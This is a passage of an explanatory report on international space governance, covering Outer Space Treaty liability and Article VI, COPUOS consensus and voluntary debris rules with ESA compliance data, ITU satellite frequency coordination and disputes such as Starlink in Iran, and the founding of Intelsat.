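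A launching state can protect itself in part by requiring the operator to repay any compensation the state owes, although this does not let the state direct the satellite. Von der Dunk recommends that a state at risk of liability insist on being the one to register the object. He also advises governments to license both activities on their territory and those of their nationals abroad, because a purely territorial law would not cover a country's own companies when they launch from elsewhere.

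Launches at sea are another gap in the liability rules. The drafters could assume that every launch would take place on a country's territory, making at least one government liable even if private companies did everything else. The Sea Launch consortium then began launching rockets from the high seas. A claimant could still try to hold liable a state that had launched the object, procured its launch or provided the facility, but it is disputed whether a company's actions count as its government's for these purposes.

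### Can Article VI stop a company on its own?

Even when the appropriate government is clear, it may have no law that covers the activity. In the United States, such a gap has led to a dispute over whether Article VI binds companies before Congress acts. The answer depends on whether the article is self-executing, meaning that American courts and agencies can apply it without further legislation.

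The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, also reviews their payloads. In 1999 it held back approval of a nuclear-powered space tug because no agency would supervise the tug in orbit. In 2016 the FAA approved the payload of Moon Express, a company planning a lunar landing, after deciding that it could satisfy Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty by holding the company to the promises in its application. The FAA warned that future missions might need new legislation.

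Montgomery, a former FAA lawyer, argues that the agency cannot use Article VI as grounds to refuse a launch. She relies on *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), in which the US Supreme Court held that the duty of UN members to comply with judgments of the International Court of Justice was not enforceable American law without an act of Congress. The Court also held that the president could not impose this duty on state courts by memorandum.

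She also reads "shall require authorization" as a promise of future action. She thinks Congress must still decide which activities need permission, what form it takes and how often inspectors should visit. She cites Arthur Goldberg, the chief American negotiator, who told the Senate that only the provisions he had identified were self-executing, and Article VI was not among them. By 2018 Congress had passed separate statutes for particular activities but still no general licensing law.

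Goehring, who had replied to Montgomery's earlier testimony to Congress, considers authorisation and supervision compulsory, though he thinks a state may choose how to carry them out. Paul Dembling, NASA's general counsel when the treaty was negotiated, also thought that Article VI imposed a treaty obligation prohibiting "strictly private, unregulated activity" in space. Montgomery gives Dembling's opinion little weight because Dembling did not address self-execution, and because only Congress could turn such a prohibition into domestic law.

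Much of the disagreement disappears once international law and American law are kept apart. Montgomery's 2018 paper is about American law, and her case against using Article VI alone to stop a company is strong in that context. Her case is weaker against the FAA's other argument, which is that Congress has authorised it to block an otherwise unlicensed payload that would jeopardise a foreign policy interest. Avoiding a breach of the Outer Space Treaty is plausibly such an interest. Montgomery answers that Congress did not want the FAA to regulate activity in orbit, but refusing a launch is not quite the same as supervising a spacecraft afterwards.

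Goehring has the stronger argument about the international duty. Montgomery suggests that governments may choose which activities to supervise, since nobody would expect an astronaut to need a licence to brush his teeth. But the article contains no exception for whole industries such as asteroid mining, and a state cannot excuse a breach by pointing to gaps in its own law. Britain and France have avoided the problem by passing laws that cover all space activities. If the United States left a new industry unregulated, other governments could accuse it of breaking the treaty, even though the companies might not have broken any law that an American court could enforce.

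## What did consensus and voluntary rules achieve in space?

The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) drafted all the UN space treaties, although it cannot order a government to do anything. Since 1962 it has worked by consensus, meaning a proposal passes without a vote if no member formally objects. This procedure brought the United States and the Soviet Union into the same agreements, but the committee has produced no treaty since 1979. Governments and space agencies have relied on voluntary guidelines instead. Enough satellites have reached the end of their working lives to estimate how many operators follow these guidelines.

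### Why COPUOS does not vote

The UN General Assembly created a temporary committee on space in December 1958, a little over a year after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Most of its 18 members were American allies or friendly to the United States. The Soviet government expected to lose every vote and refused to attend. Poland and Czechoslovakia joined the boycott, and India and the United Arab Republic stayed away too. The committee met in 1959 without these five members.

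That December the Assembly replaced it with a permanent committee of 24 members, with more seats for Soviet allies and neutral countries. The two superpowers then argued for two years about who should chair it and how it should make decisions. On 19 March 1962 the members agreed to decide by consensus, according to UNOOSA's *Introduction to the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2025), a briefing by the UN office that serves as the committee's secretariat. Consensus is slightly less demanding than unanimity, because a government that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent.

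COPUOS has a Scientific and Technical Subcommittee and a Legal Subcommittee, each of which meets for two weeks early in the year. The full committee meets in June and reports to the General Assembly, which acts on its proposals in December. Since all three bodies work by consensus, one objection in February can delay a proposal for a year. In 1962 the Scientific and Technical Subcommittee agreed on a programme at its first session, but the Legal Subcommittee reached no agreement.

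### From a declaration to a treaty

The Soviet government wanted a binding treaty on space, but the United States preferred to begin with a resolution. In October 1963 the General Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons into orbit. In December it unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles, including free exploration, the ban on national appropriation and the compromise over private companies. Neither text was binding, so governments could try out the rules before committing themselves.

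In June 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted draft treaties. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space. The United States accepted the wider scope, and the Legal Subcommittee settled most of the text that summer. The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967 and entered into force in October. The negotiators moved quickly partly because they could copy much of the declaration. Both countries were also racing to the Moon, and neither could be sure of arriving first, so each had a reason to stop the other from claiming it.

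The treaty had 116 parties by the end of 2024, according to Secure World Foundation (2025), an American space policy organisation. COPUOS followed the treaty with a 1968 agreement on rescuing astronauts, and then the Liability and Registration Conventions.

### The Moon Agreement

The 1979 Moon Agreement was the committee's last treaty. Article 11 declares the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and bars any state, company or person from owning them while they are still in the ground. It also calls for a mining regime, one purpose of which is an "equitable sharing" of the benefits among all parties, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that have contributed to exploration.

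The text leaves open how large anyone's share would be, who would run the regime, and whether companies could mine before it existed. This made agreement possible in the committee, but each side read the clause in its own way. S. Neil Hosenball, NASA's general counsel and the chief American negotiator, defended the agreement before a Senate subcommittee in 1980. The L5 Society, which campaigned for human settlements in space, led the opposition. Its lobbyist, Leigh Ratiner, argued that the agreement threatened free enterprise and private property. Governments were negotiating an international authority for seabed mining in the same years, and American critics feared that a majority of developing countries would control a similar body for the Moon.

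The main space powers have not joined the Moon Agreement, and France and India signed it but have not ratified it. Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024, leaving 17 parties.

Both superpowers had allowed the Moon Agreement to pass COPUOS by consensus, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. A government gives up little by not objecting to a draft, because it can still decline to ratify the treaty. Consensus in COPUOS is therefore weak evidence that a government will accept a burdensome obligation.

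### What consensus bought and what it cost

The main benefit of consensus was that both superpowers took part. If the committee had voted, the United States and its allies could have passed a treaty over Soviet objections, but it would not have bound the Soviet Union, which carried out half the world's space activity. The consensus rule gave the Soviet government a veto it already had in practice. Jenet, Schuman and colleagues call the committee the only global forum where all established and emerging space nations discuss these matters together (*Is COPUOS at a turning point?*, 2026).

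The General Assembly once adopted principles for a space activity without consensus. COPUOS could not agree on principles for television broadcasts from satellites directly to homes in other countries, because many governments wanted a right to refuse such broadcasts and Western governments defended the free flow of information. In 1982 the Assembly adopted a set of principles by 107 votes to 13, with the United States and several other Western countries voting against. The principles have had little influence on broadcasting.

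Consensus has led to delay and vague wording. Since the 1960s, the Legal Subcommittee has discussed where airspace ends and outer space begins. Its working group on the subject now meets every second year and, according to UNOOSA, still considers both proposals for a definition and arguments that no definition is needed.

Because every member has a veto, a single government can also block routine business. In February 2026 the United States rejected the term "developing countries" in favour of "countries in special situations". China and others insisted on the old term in June, and the delegates could not agree on a substitute. Martinez (2026) reports in *COPUOS at a turning point* that the June session ended without an agreed report, which left the committee with no agenda or timetable for 2027. At that session, one delegation complained of reports "many pages long with barely any decision"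 (United Nations, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session*).

Martinez blames geopolitical tension, a shortage of UN money and the committee's growth to 110 members, whose differing aims mean that texts have to be "watered down". But growth cannot explain why treaty-making ended, because the committee had only 47 members when it finished the Moon Agreement, and most of the others joined after it had stopped producing treaties. Newcomers also did not cause the dispute over "developing countries", in which the United States and China took opposite sides. Consensus worked best when two governments dominated spaceflight and both wanted an agreement.

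COPUOS members are considering shorter reports and fewer agenda items, but Martinez describes them as resolute about keeping consensus. Small countries have good reason to keep it, since consensus gives them a veto, which brings them more influence than their space programmes could.

### Keeping other worlds clean

With treaties out of reach, space officials turned to soft law. UNOOSA's briefing calls the committee's operational guidelines "The treaties of our times". But the oldest voluntary rules in space come from scientists. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), which an international council of scientific unions founded in 1958, issues a policy on planetary protection. The policy is meant to stop spacecraft from carrying Earth's microbes to places where scientists might look for life, and from bringing anything harmful back.

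In 1964 COSPAR recommended that a planetary lander have less than a one in 10,000 chance of carrying a living organism. Its later policy sorts missions into five categories by destination and what they will do there. A mission to the Sun has no special requirements. An ordinary Mars lander may carry no more than 300,000 bacterial spores on its exposed surfaces, and missions that bring back samples from Mars face the strictest rules.

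COSPAR cannot penalise anyone, but lawyers often use its policy to interpret the Outer Space Treaty's duty to avoid "harmful contamination". NASA and ESA (the European Space Agency) write the policy into their mission requirements and pay for the cleaning and testing. They have a strong scientific reason to do so, because a microbe from Earth could ruin a search for life on Mars.

A private group without that motive showed how easy the policy was to ignore. Beresheet, a lunar lander built by the Israeli non-profit SpaceIL and its industrial partner, left Florida on a SpaceX rocket in February 2019 and crashed on the Moon in April. It carried an archive of human knowledge from the Arch Mission Foundation, an American group. In August the group's founder, Nova Spivack, disclosed that the archive also contained thousands of dehydrated tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive for years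 without water, and said he had not told SpaceIL.

The tardigrades probably did no harm, since they could not feed or reproduce on the Moon. COSPAR's rules for lunar missions mainly required documentation, so the foundation could probably have sent them openly. But the American officials who reviewed the launch could consider only what the applicants had declared. The public learned of the tardigrades because the person responsible chose to talk about them, and no government publicly penalised anyone.

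### The debris guidelines

The main rules on space debris come from a group of space agencies. NASA began bilateral exchanges with other agencies in the 1980s, and in 1993 the American, European, Japanese and Russian agencies founded the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC). It has since grown to 13 members, including the Chinese and Indian agencies. Because the group is small and every member has engineers who work on debris, it can settle technical questions that would be hard to negotiate among a hundred diplomats.

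In guidelines published in 2002, the IADC asked operators to avoid releasing objects during normal operations, prevent break-ups, avoid collisions and clear busy orbits after a mission. It also included the 25-year limit for low Earth orbit, which NASA had already adopted for its own missions in the 1990s. COPUOS approved shorter, more general guidelines in 2007, and several governments put the IADC's measures into national law.

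COPUOS then spent most of a decade on broader guidelines for the long-term sustainability of space activities. Martinez chaired the working group that drafted them. In 2019 the committee adopted 21 guidelines on regulation, safe operations, international cooperation and research. It did not adopt several others because its members could not agree on them.

The committee's progress since then has been slow. Guideline B.1 asks governments to exchange contact details for operators and information about objects in orbit, and guideline B.4 asks for checks on whether a spacecraft will pass dangerously close to another object. These are mostly coordination problems, since both operators gain if they can reach each other before a near miss. Yet in June 2026 an expert group could not agree on recommendations for implementing the two guidelines, and in November it was still drafting them, according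 to WAM's *UAE reaffirms commitment to international cooperation, space sustainability at UN* (2026). More than seven years after the committee adopted the guideline on contact details, one of the draft recommendations would create round-the-clock contact points for satellite operators.

### Anti-satellite tests

In January 2007 China fired a missile at one of its own old weather satellites, Fengyun-1C, about 850 kilometres up. The collision produced more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track, and at that height many will stay in orbit for decades. China's space agency belonged to the IADC, whose guidelines advise against deliberate destruction that creates long-lived debris. A few months later China joined the consensus in COPUOS on guidelines with similar advice.

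The next two countries to destroy satellites chose much lower targets. The United States shot down a failed reconnaissance satellite in 2008 and India hit one of its own in 2019. Both were below 300 kilometres, and most of the debris fell back within months. The guidelines recommend low altitudes if a state does destroy a satellite, and both governments stressed that their debris would be short-lived. They may have been following the guidelines, avoiding the criticism China had received, or protecting their own satellites.

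Russia was less careful in November 2021, when it destroyed the satellite Cosmos 1408 at an altitude of nearly 500 kilometres. The test created more than 1,500 trackable pieces, and the crew of the International Space Station, which included two Russians, had to shelter in their capsules. Re-entries of debris from the test peaked in 2022 and have since declined, according to ESA (2025).

Two weeks before the Russian test, a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 8 to set up a working group on responsible conduct in space. Russia and China voted against it, according to Payload's *UN Committee Votes “Yes” on Space Norms Resolution*. The working group could adopt a report only by consensus, and it finished in 2023 without adopting one.

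In April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from the ground, air or sea, and more than 30 countries have made the same pledge. That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to do the same. China and Russia voted against the resolution and India abstained. They are the only other countries that have destroyed satellites with such missiles, and none of them has accepted the moratorium. The United States gave up relatively little, because it had already shown that its missiles could reach a satellite.

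China and Russia instead propose a treaty against placing weapons in space. The United States objects that their draft lacks effective verification and does not cover ground-based missiles, the type China and Russia both used in their tests. India supports a binding treaty, and its delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026 that voluntary measures "can complement, but not substitute a legally binding instrument", according to News India Times' *At UNGA, India reaffirms support for a legally binding treaty* (2026). The two sides therefore disagree about what to ban as well as whether the ban should be binding.

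### How many operators follow the disposal rules?

ESA's annual debris survey (2026) provides the best evidence on compliance. ESA follows spacecraft in tracking catalogues rather than asking operators whether they complied, because some might not answer. It treats a satellite in low orbit as retired once it has gone at least a calendar year without manoeuvring. For satellites that cannot manoeuvre, it estimates mission length from similar missions. It then calculates how long the air at that height, which thickens when the Sun is active, will take to bring the satellite down.

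ESA cannot tell from tracking data whether an operator has emptied the fuel tanks to prevent an explosion, and it sometimes reclassifies satellites when it revises its estimates. But a government cannot improve its score by submitting a favorable report about itself.

Among satellites retired from low orbit since 2020, compliance varies a great deal with mass. Adding up ESA's categories gives these approximate shares:

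| Mass of satellite | Leaves low orbit within 25 years | Leaves low orbit within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99% | 92% |
| 10 to 100 kg | 88% | 67% |
| 100 to 1,000 kg | 92% | 88% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 57% | 40% |

Most of the small satellites comply without doing anything, because they fly so low that the air brings them down in time. Satellites that would otherwise stay up too long are a better test of the rule. Over the past decade, the share of these that met the 25-year limit ranged from 5 to 85 per cent depending on the year, with a clear upward trend. For a five-year limit, the range was 5 to 65 per cent.

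Compliance is higher for rocket stages. Of those that needed action to meet the 25-year limit, between 45 and 90 per cent have met it, again depending on the year. Operators now steer more than 65 per cent of stages to a controlled re-entry, up from 10 per cent a decade ago.

Geostationary orbit has no air to drag old satellites down, so the IADC asks operators to raise them out of the way. One way to comply is to raise the lowest point of the new orbit by at least 235 kilometres, plus a margin for the pressure of sunlight. The margin in kilometres is 1,000 times the satellite's reflectivity coefficient times its area-to-mass ratio in square metres per kilogram. A satellite with a coefficient of 1.5 and a ratio of 0.04 would need to climb 295 kilometres. Over the past decade, 85 to 100 per cent of retiring satellites attempted the move each year and 70 to 90 per cent succeeded, although 2015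 and 2022 were exceptions.

### How much credit do the guidelines deserve?

Large satellite constellations account for much of the recent improvement in low orbit. ESA finds that almost 90 per cent of constellation satellites work in orbits low enough to decay naturally within the 25-year limit. Their operators have commercial reasons to fly low, since signals travel a shorter distance and a dead satellite that falls quickly is less likely to hit the rest of the fleet. Other satellites have a much worse record. In its forecasts for low orbit, ESA assumes that 15 per cent of satellites outside constellations will be disposed of successfully, based on performance since 2017. For constellations it assumes 90 per cent unless it has better information.

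Some of the engineering changes also came before the guidelines. Leftover fuel had caused explosions in the upper stages of American Delta rockets until their operators began burning it off in 1981. Europe made a similar change to its Ariane rockets in 1990, three years before the IADC existed. The agencies had learned from their own accidents, and the guidelines later spread the practice to others.

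Consensus and voluntary rules have not spread break-up prevention everywhere. ESA counts an average of 9.8 accidental or unexplained break-ups a year over the past two decades, slightly more than the average for the whole space age. Because launches have multiplied, the risk per launch has probably fallen. But break-ups in 2024, mostly related to propulsion, added more than 3,000 tracked fragments. Some designs have broken up repeatedly, including the upper stage of China's Long March 6A.

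National licences also deserve some of the credit, because regulators can refuse them, whereas the IADC can only publish advice. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the guidelines they copy, which gave regulators a limit that other countries already accepted and that was therefore easier to impose on their own companies. The FCC adopted its stricter five-year rule in 2022, and ESA set the same limit for its own projects in 2023, while the IADC's limit remained 25 years.

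Compliance patterns suggest that self-interest matters a great deal. Operators in geostationary orbit share a single narrow ring, so a dead satellite left there threatens their own business, and most of them pay for the fuel to move it. Compliance is worst among heavy satellites in low orbit, where it often takes a lot of fuel and mainly benefits others. Some of these satellites were designed before the guidelines existed, so the compliance rate for heavy satellites may improve as newer ones retire. Even so, the guidelines have worked best where compliance took little effort or operators already had a reason to comply.

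Better compliance has not made low orbit safe. ESA considers the usual target of 90 per cent successful disposal too low to reduce the amount of debris, and expects collisions to keep adding fragments even if nobody launches anything again. In its index of debris risk, objects that no longer work account for 96 per cent of the danger in low orbit, and spent rocket stages alone for 65 per cent. Operators abandoned many of these objects before the guidelines existed, so disposal rules for new missions will not remove them.

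## How does the ITU allocate orbits and frequencies without power to punish?

Two satellites that use the same frequency to serve the same part of the Earth can drown out each other's signals, even when they are far apart. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, runs a registration system that usually prevents this. The ITU can refuse to register a satellite's frequencies and can sometimes delete an entry, but it cannot fine an operator or switch off a transmitter.

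Ferguson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars*, trace the ITU to 1865, when 20 European states met in Paris to organise their telegraph networks. Radio later brought interference and a commercial dispute in which operators of Marconi equipment could not communicate with stations using rival equipment. The ITU now has 193 member states with one vote each, although they mostly decide by consensus. More than 900 companies and other industry members take part without a vote.

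The binding rules are in the Radio Regulations, a treaty that dates from 1906. Governments revise it every few years at a World Radiocommunication Conference. ITU staff in the Radiocommunication Bureau handle filings, and the 12 part-time members of the Radio Regulations Board deal with disputed cases.

### From a filing to an entry in the register

A satellite operator cannot apply to the ITU directly, so its government files on its behalf. For a communications satellite in geostationary orbit, the government sends the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau a coordination request giving the satellite's position, frequencies, signal strength and service area. The date the Bureau receives the request matters because later applicants generally have to accommodate earlier ones.

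The Bureau checks the request and publishes it for other governments to see. The regulations allow four months for this, but in March 2026 it was taking 14 months, according to the ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026).

Other governments then have four months to say that the new satellite could affect their own systems. A common test for geostationary satellites is whether the new satellite would raise the noise in an existing system's receivers by more than 6 per cent. If it would, the two governments have to coordinate. In practice, engineers from both operators look for a compromise. The new satellite might move a degree or two along the orbit, reduce its power or avoid part of the frequency band. The ITU can help with the calculations but does not impose a solution.

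A government that misses the deadline can lose its chance to object. This became a problem for Iran in 2026, when it reported that American and Israeli attacks had damaged its telecommunications network. At Iran's request, the Bureau treated the country as having objected to every filing since 28 February that might affect it. By July Iran was sending comments again, and the Board told the Bureau to check whether the arrangement was still necessary (ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026)).

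After coordination, the government notifies the Bureau of the frequency assignment, which is its authorisation for the satellite to use particular frequencies under stated conditions. If the assignment meets the rules, the Bureau enters it in the Master International Frequency Register, which gives it international recognition. Other governments must then take it into account when they make their own assignments, and a later user that causes it harmful interference must stop the interference.

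A hostile government cannot keep another country's satellite out of the register indefinitely. The Bureau can record an assignment even when coordination with one government has failed, but the newcomer must then eliminate any harmful interference it causes to that government's system.

### Why most operators follow the procedure

Avoiding interference is largely a coordination problem, since an operator that transmits over its neighbour's signal usually disrupts its own service too. A large communications satellite can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and work for 15 years or more, so its owner wants some assurance that a competitor will not start using the same frequencies next to it a few years after launch. Recognition in the register provides that assurance, and lenders have good reason to ask for it before financing a satellite.

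The ITU relies on national regulators for enforcement. They write ITU requirements into the licences they issue, so an operator that ignores its coordination agreements can face penalties from its own regulator.

The Board can also withdraw recognition from satellites that do not exist or no longer operate. In July 2026 it ordered the deletion of BLMIT-1, a Chinese satellite network. The Bureau had asked China to identify the satellite using the frequencies and sent two reminders, but received no reply.

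At the same meeting the Board refused Australia a two-year extension for its AUSSAT-H-160E filing, which has deadlines in May 2027 and January 2028. The satellite meant to use those frequencies, Optus-11, is about four years late and cannot launch before mid-2028. Australia pleaded force majeure, meaning an unforeseeable event beyond the operator's control. The Board replied that the operator had chosen a complex design on an unproven platform and accepted the risk. The Board refused a similar request from Britain in November 2025, after an untested space tug failed, according to Space Intel Report.

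No one could have forced either government to take its satellites out of service if it had ignored the deadline. Both asked for more time anyway, which suggests that they value the recognition they stood to lose.

### Paper satellites

Because filing for a satellite costs far less than building one, governments have filed for many "paper satellites" that nobody has firm plans to build. In the late 1980s Tonga, which had no satellites, filed for 16 geostationary positions. After established operators protested, it kept only some of them, and it leased positions to foreign companies. In 2021 Rwanda filed for a constellation of more than 300,000 satellites, many times the number then in orbit. Because of such filings, serious applicants have to coordinate with systems that may never exist.

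The ITU's main defence is a deadline that gives an operator seven years from the date of the filing to bring the frequencies into use. This works reasonably well for a single geostationary satellite, but an operator planning a constellation in lower orbits can meet the deadline with one satellite in one of the planned orbital planes. ITU studies summarised by the FCC recommended keeping that rule but adding later milestones.

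The need for milestones grew after 2011, when the ITU began receiving filings for constellations of hundreds or thousands of satellites. In 2019 governments agreed that operators in certain frequency bands must deploy 10 per cent of a constellation within two years of the end of the seven-year period, 50 per cent within five years and all of it within seven.

Suppose the Bureau receives a filing for 10,000 satellites on 1 January 2027. The operator would face these deadlines:

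| Deadline | Satellites due | Consequence of falling short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2034 | 1 | The filing lapses |
| 1 January 2036 | 1,000 | Constellation limited to 10 times the number deployed |
| 1 January 2039 | 5,000 | Constellation limited to twice the number deployed |
| 1 January 2041 | 10,000 | Constellation limited to the number deployed |

If the operator had only 600 satellites in orbit at the start of 2036, it would have to cut its planned constellation to 6,000. If it met that milestone but had only 3,000 in orbit in 2039, the limit would also be 6,000. If it finished with 8,000 in 2041, it would keep its rights for those 8,000. As SpaceNews explained when governments adopted the milestones, an operator that falls behind loses rights in proportion to the number of satellites it has failed to launch.

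The deadlines for Norway's STEAM-2B filing, which covers a constellation of 1,584 satellites, follow the same pattern. The ITU lists milestones on 1 January of 2026, 2029 and 2031.

These rules are lenient. In the example, a single satellite would be enough to hold a claim to a 10,000-satellite constellation until 2036, nine years after the filing. An operator that misses a milestone also keeps its rights for the satellites it has already launched. The leniency is partly deliberate, because large constellations take years to build. According to ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems*, the milestones are meant to keep the register reasonably close to actual deployment and to balance preventing "spectrum warehousing" against operators' needs. In 2023 governments added rules for constellations that change after passing their milestones.

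The Board can be flexible with operators that miss a milestone. It excused Liechtenstein's 3ECOM-1 constellation from its first milestone in 2023, partly because the operator had a plan to meet the second, due on 10 June 2026. By 2026 that plan had changed, and the operator was negotiating to launch 24 satellites in May, but the rocket it intended to use failed in January. The operator signed a contract with another launch company two days after the deadline.

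In July the Board asked why the plan had changed and whether the satellites would have been ready. It paused the deadline while it waited for answers. Space Intel Report later reported that the ITU had granted an extension to Open Cosmos, apparently the operator in this case, but had halved the operator's constellation.

### First come, first served

Giving priority to the earliest filing favours countries that already have money and engineers. By the 1970s many developing countries feared that the best geostationary positions would be taken before they could afford a satellite. In the Bogotá Declaration of 1976, eight equatorial countries claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. Other governments rejected the claim, which was hard to reconcile with the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation.

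The wider complaint had more success, partly because each country has one vote in the ITU. The ITU's constitution now describes frequencies and orbits as limited natural resources and calls for equitable access to them, taking account of the special needs of developing countries.

Governments answered the complaint by reserving some positions in advance. A conference in 1977 allotted positions and channels for television satellites to countries outside the Americas, and another did the same for the Americas in 1983. In 1988 governments agreed to give every country at least one geostationary position for general communications in specified bands. A country can take up its allotment decades later without losing its place to earlier applicants.

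The United States and other countries with satellite industries had argued that reserved positions would lie idle and that a fixed plan would tie everyone to the technology of the day. They were right to expect idle positions, because many countries still cannot afford their own satellite, and a satellite that serves only one small country is hard to finance. But that does not answer the objection that first-come, first-served allocation might have left these countries with no usable position by the time they could pay for a satellite.

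Several countries can share the cost. In July 2025 Angola asked the Board to allow eight filings on behalf of 16 southern African states (ITU) under a special procedure that makes it easier for developing countries to obtain frequencies in the bands covered by the 1988 plan. By early 2026 the Bureau had created a special publication for filings under that procedure.

The allotment plans cover only some frequencies in geostationary orbit. Priority among constellations in low orbit still depends on the date of filing, so later operators have to plan around SpaceX's satellites.

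Developing countries also get no general relief from the deadlines. In July 2026 the Board noted that it can extend a deadline only for force majeure or for delays caused by another satellite on the same rocket. Several developing countries had asked for extensions on other grounds, but the ITU had not yet done the study needed to set criteria for such extensions.

### Starlink in Iran

The ITU has had much less success when a government does not want to comply. Iran has not licensed SpaceX's Starlink, which provides internet access through small satellite terminals, but many Iranians use smuggled terminals to get around government censorship.

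Under the Radio Regulations, a transmitter needs a licence from the country where it operates. Resolution 22, which governments adopted in 2019, requires the government that filed for the satellites to limit ground terminals to territories where they are authorised, "to the extent practicable". Norway filed for the Starlink satellites in this dispute, and the filing lists the United States as an associated administration.

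Iran's complaint first came before the Board in March 2023, according to ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic*. Iran then sent measurements showing that a terminal inside the country could connect to the internet through Starlink. That October the Board asked Norway and the United States to have the terminals disabled immediately.

The United States and Norway told the ITU that SpaceX had not authorised the use of Starlink in Iran and that the Iranian government might be the user, de Selding reports in *US, Norway duck issue of illicit Starlink use in Iran*. The United States also argued that it was impractical for an operator to check the location of every terminal. In March 2024 the Board observed that Starlink showed users in Iran a warning in English and Persian, which suggested that it was already checking their location.

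SpaceX disabled the terminals that Iran had individually identified, but the service remained available. The parties then disagreed about who had to find the rest. Norway and the United States wanted Iran to provide evidence of specific terminals, and Iran replied that it could not find every small, portable device in a large, mountainous country. The Board agreed with Iran that the operator's duty did not depend on Iran identifying each terminal, although it complained that Iran had not described its own efforts to find them.

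In November 2025 the Board noted that Starlink had recently disabled more than 2,500 illegal terminals in another area. Norway would not make Starlink do the same in Iran unless the rules explicitly required it. The text gives some support to this position, since the Board itself had called the duty to use all available means "implied". But Norway could hardly claim that disabling the terminals was impracticable when Starlink had done it elsewhere.

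In March 2026 the Board found that Norway was not complying with its obligations, but concluded that it had no authority to suspend Starlink's frequency assignments for that reason. The Board can therefore remove a satellite from the register if it is not operating, but cannot suspend one because its government breaks Resolution 22. The United States maintained that the Board was exceeding its mandate. Neither Norway nor the United States replied to Iran's next complaint, and in July the Board repeated its requests.

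The main consequence so far has been publicity. The Board has published the history of the dispute on a dedicated web page, despite concerns from Norway and the United States. It will also raise the problem at the 2027 World Radiocommunication Conference, where governments could change the rule.

The usual reasons to comply are missing here. Iran was not complaining of harmful interference, so the terminals do not damage Starlink's own service. SpaceX can keep its recognition without disabling the terminals, and disabling them would help the Iranian government censor the internet. Many people will therefore sympathise with Norway and the United States, but their refusal still shows how little the ITU can do when two governments prefer to ignore it.

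### Deliberate jamming

A government that jams a signal wants to cause the interference that registration is designed to prevent, so it gains nothing from coordinating with its target, and registration does not protect the target. The ITU's constitution also leaves governments largely free to operate military radio equipment, although they are supposed to avoid harmful interference as far as possible.

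In mid-2024 France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden reported several cases of interference with satellites. The operators Eutelsat and SES said it came from Russia (Space Intel Report). The ITU's Radio Regulations Board called on Russia to stop any deliberate interference, but could not force it to comply.

Two years later, Lithuania was still reporting interference near its border with Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic. Someone was jamming satellite navigation signals and transmitting false ones, and there was interference on mobile networks too. Lithuania and Russia had met about the navigation signals by March 2026, but in July the ITU recorded that Russia had not responded to the latest reports. The Board urged Russia to prevent the transmissions and offered to support another meeting.

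Russia has used the same procedure as a complainant, telling the Board that someone in Ukraine had been deliberately jamming its Yamal 402 satellite since January 2025, disrupting television and civilian communications in Russia. The Board urged Ukraine to obey the rules and asked the Bureau to invite Ukraine to investigate if the interference continued. Jamming is useful in war, so neither country is likely to stop at the Board's request.

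Interference sometimes stops after a country complains. Interference with a French satellite network stopped shortly before the Board was due to discuss it in March 2026. Britain had complained of interference with a BBC shortwave frequency, and by July both British and Chinese monitoring showed that the frequency was clear. The threat of an open discussion may have helped, but the Board did not establish what caused either change.

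Governments can resist the ITU in peacetime too. Italian radio stations have interfered with FM broadcasts in neighbouring countries for years, and in July 2026 the Board was "deeply disappointed" by Italy's lack of progress. The same Board and regulations apply to these ground stations as to satellites. Stopping the interference would mean closing or changing Italian stations mainly for the benefit of foreign listeners.

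Italy has been more attentive to the European Commission, which can take member states to court and seek fines. In March 2026, Italy told the ITU what it was doing to satisfy the Commission and avoid legal action. When the Commission opened proceedings anyway, Italy temporarily suspended its FM coordination talks with France, citing those proceedings.

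## How did Intelsat share control between a dominant state and its allies?

Unlike the ITU, which coordinates satellites that other organisations own, Intelsat (the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization) owned its satellites and could refuse service to members that did not pay. The United States founded it in 1964 with a group of mostly allied countries. At the time, only the United States had launched communications satellites, and the founders had to settle how much control it would share. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) argues that governments could use a similar arrangement to build advanced AI together.

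### Why the United States did not act alone

In 1960 the telephone company AT&T told the FCC that it planned a global satellite network. AT&T handled almost all international calls from the United States, and most of them went to Europe, so it had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries. It was also working on medium-altitude satellites, which needed much more expensive ground stations than geostationary ones. But the Kennedy administration wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and to have a quick success in the space race.

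In the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, the US Congress made it national policy to build a commercial satellite system "in conjunction and in cooperation with other countries". The act led to the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company subject to government influence. Telecommunications companies and the public each held half its shares, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors.

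The United States needed other governments to allow ground stations on their territory, and a system imposed by Washington would have made poor propaganda. It did not need foreign money or technology, since COMSAT raised $200 million from investors in June 1964 and had already ordered its first satellite.

American officials also expected their advantage to shrink. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), written for talks in Rome that February, predicted that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years". It also predicted that the Europeans would demand assurances about the organisation's later structure in return for letting COMSAT manage it at first.

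The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc. *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* describes their dispute with COMSAT, which preferred to deal with each country separately. The Europeans replied that they were "determined to negotiate in common" and got their way. The United States insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

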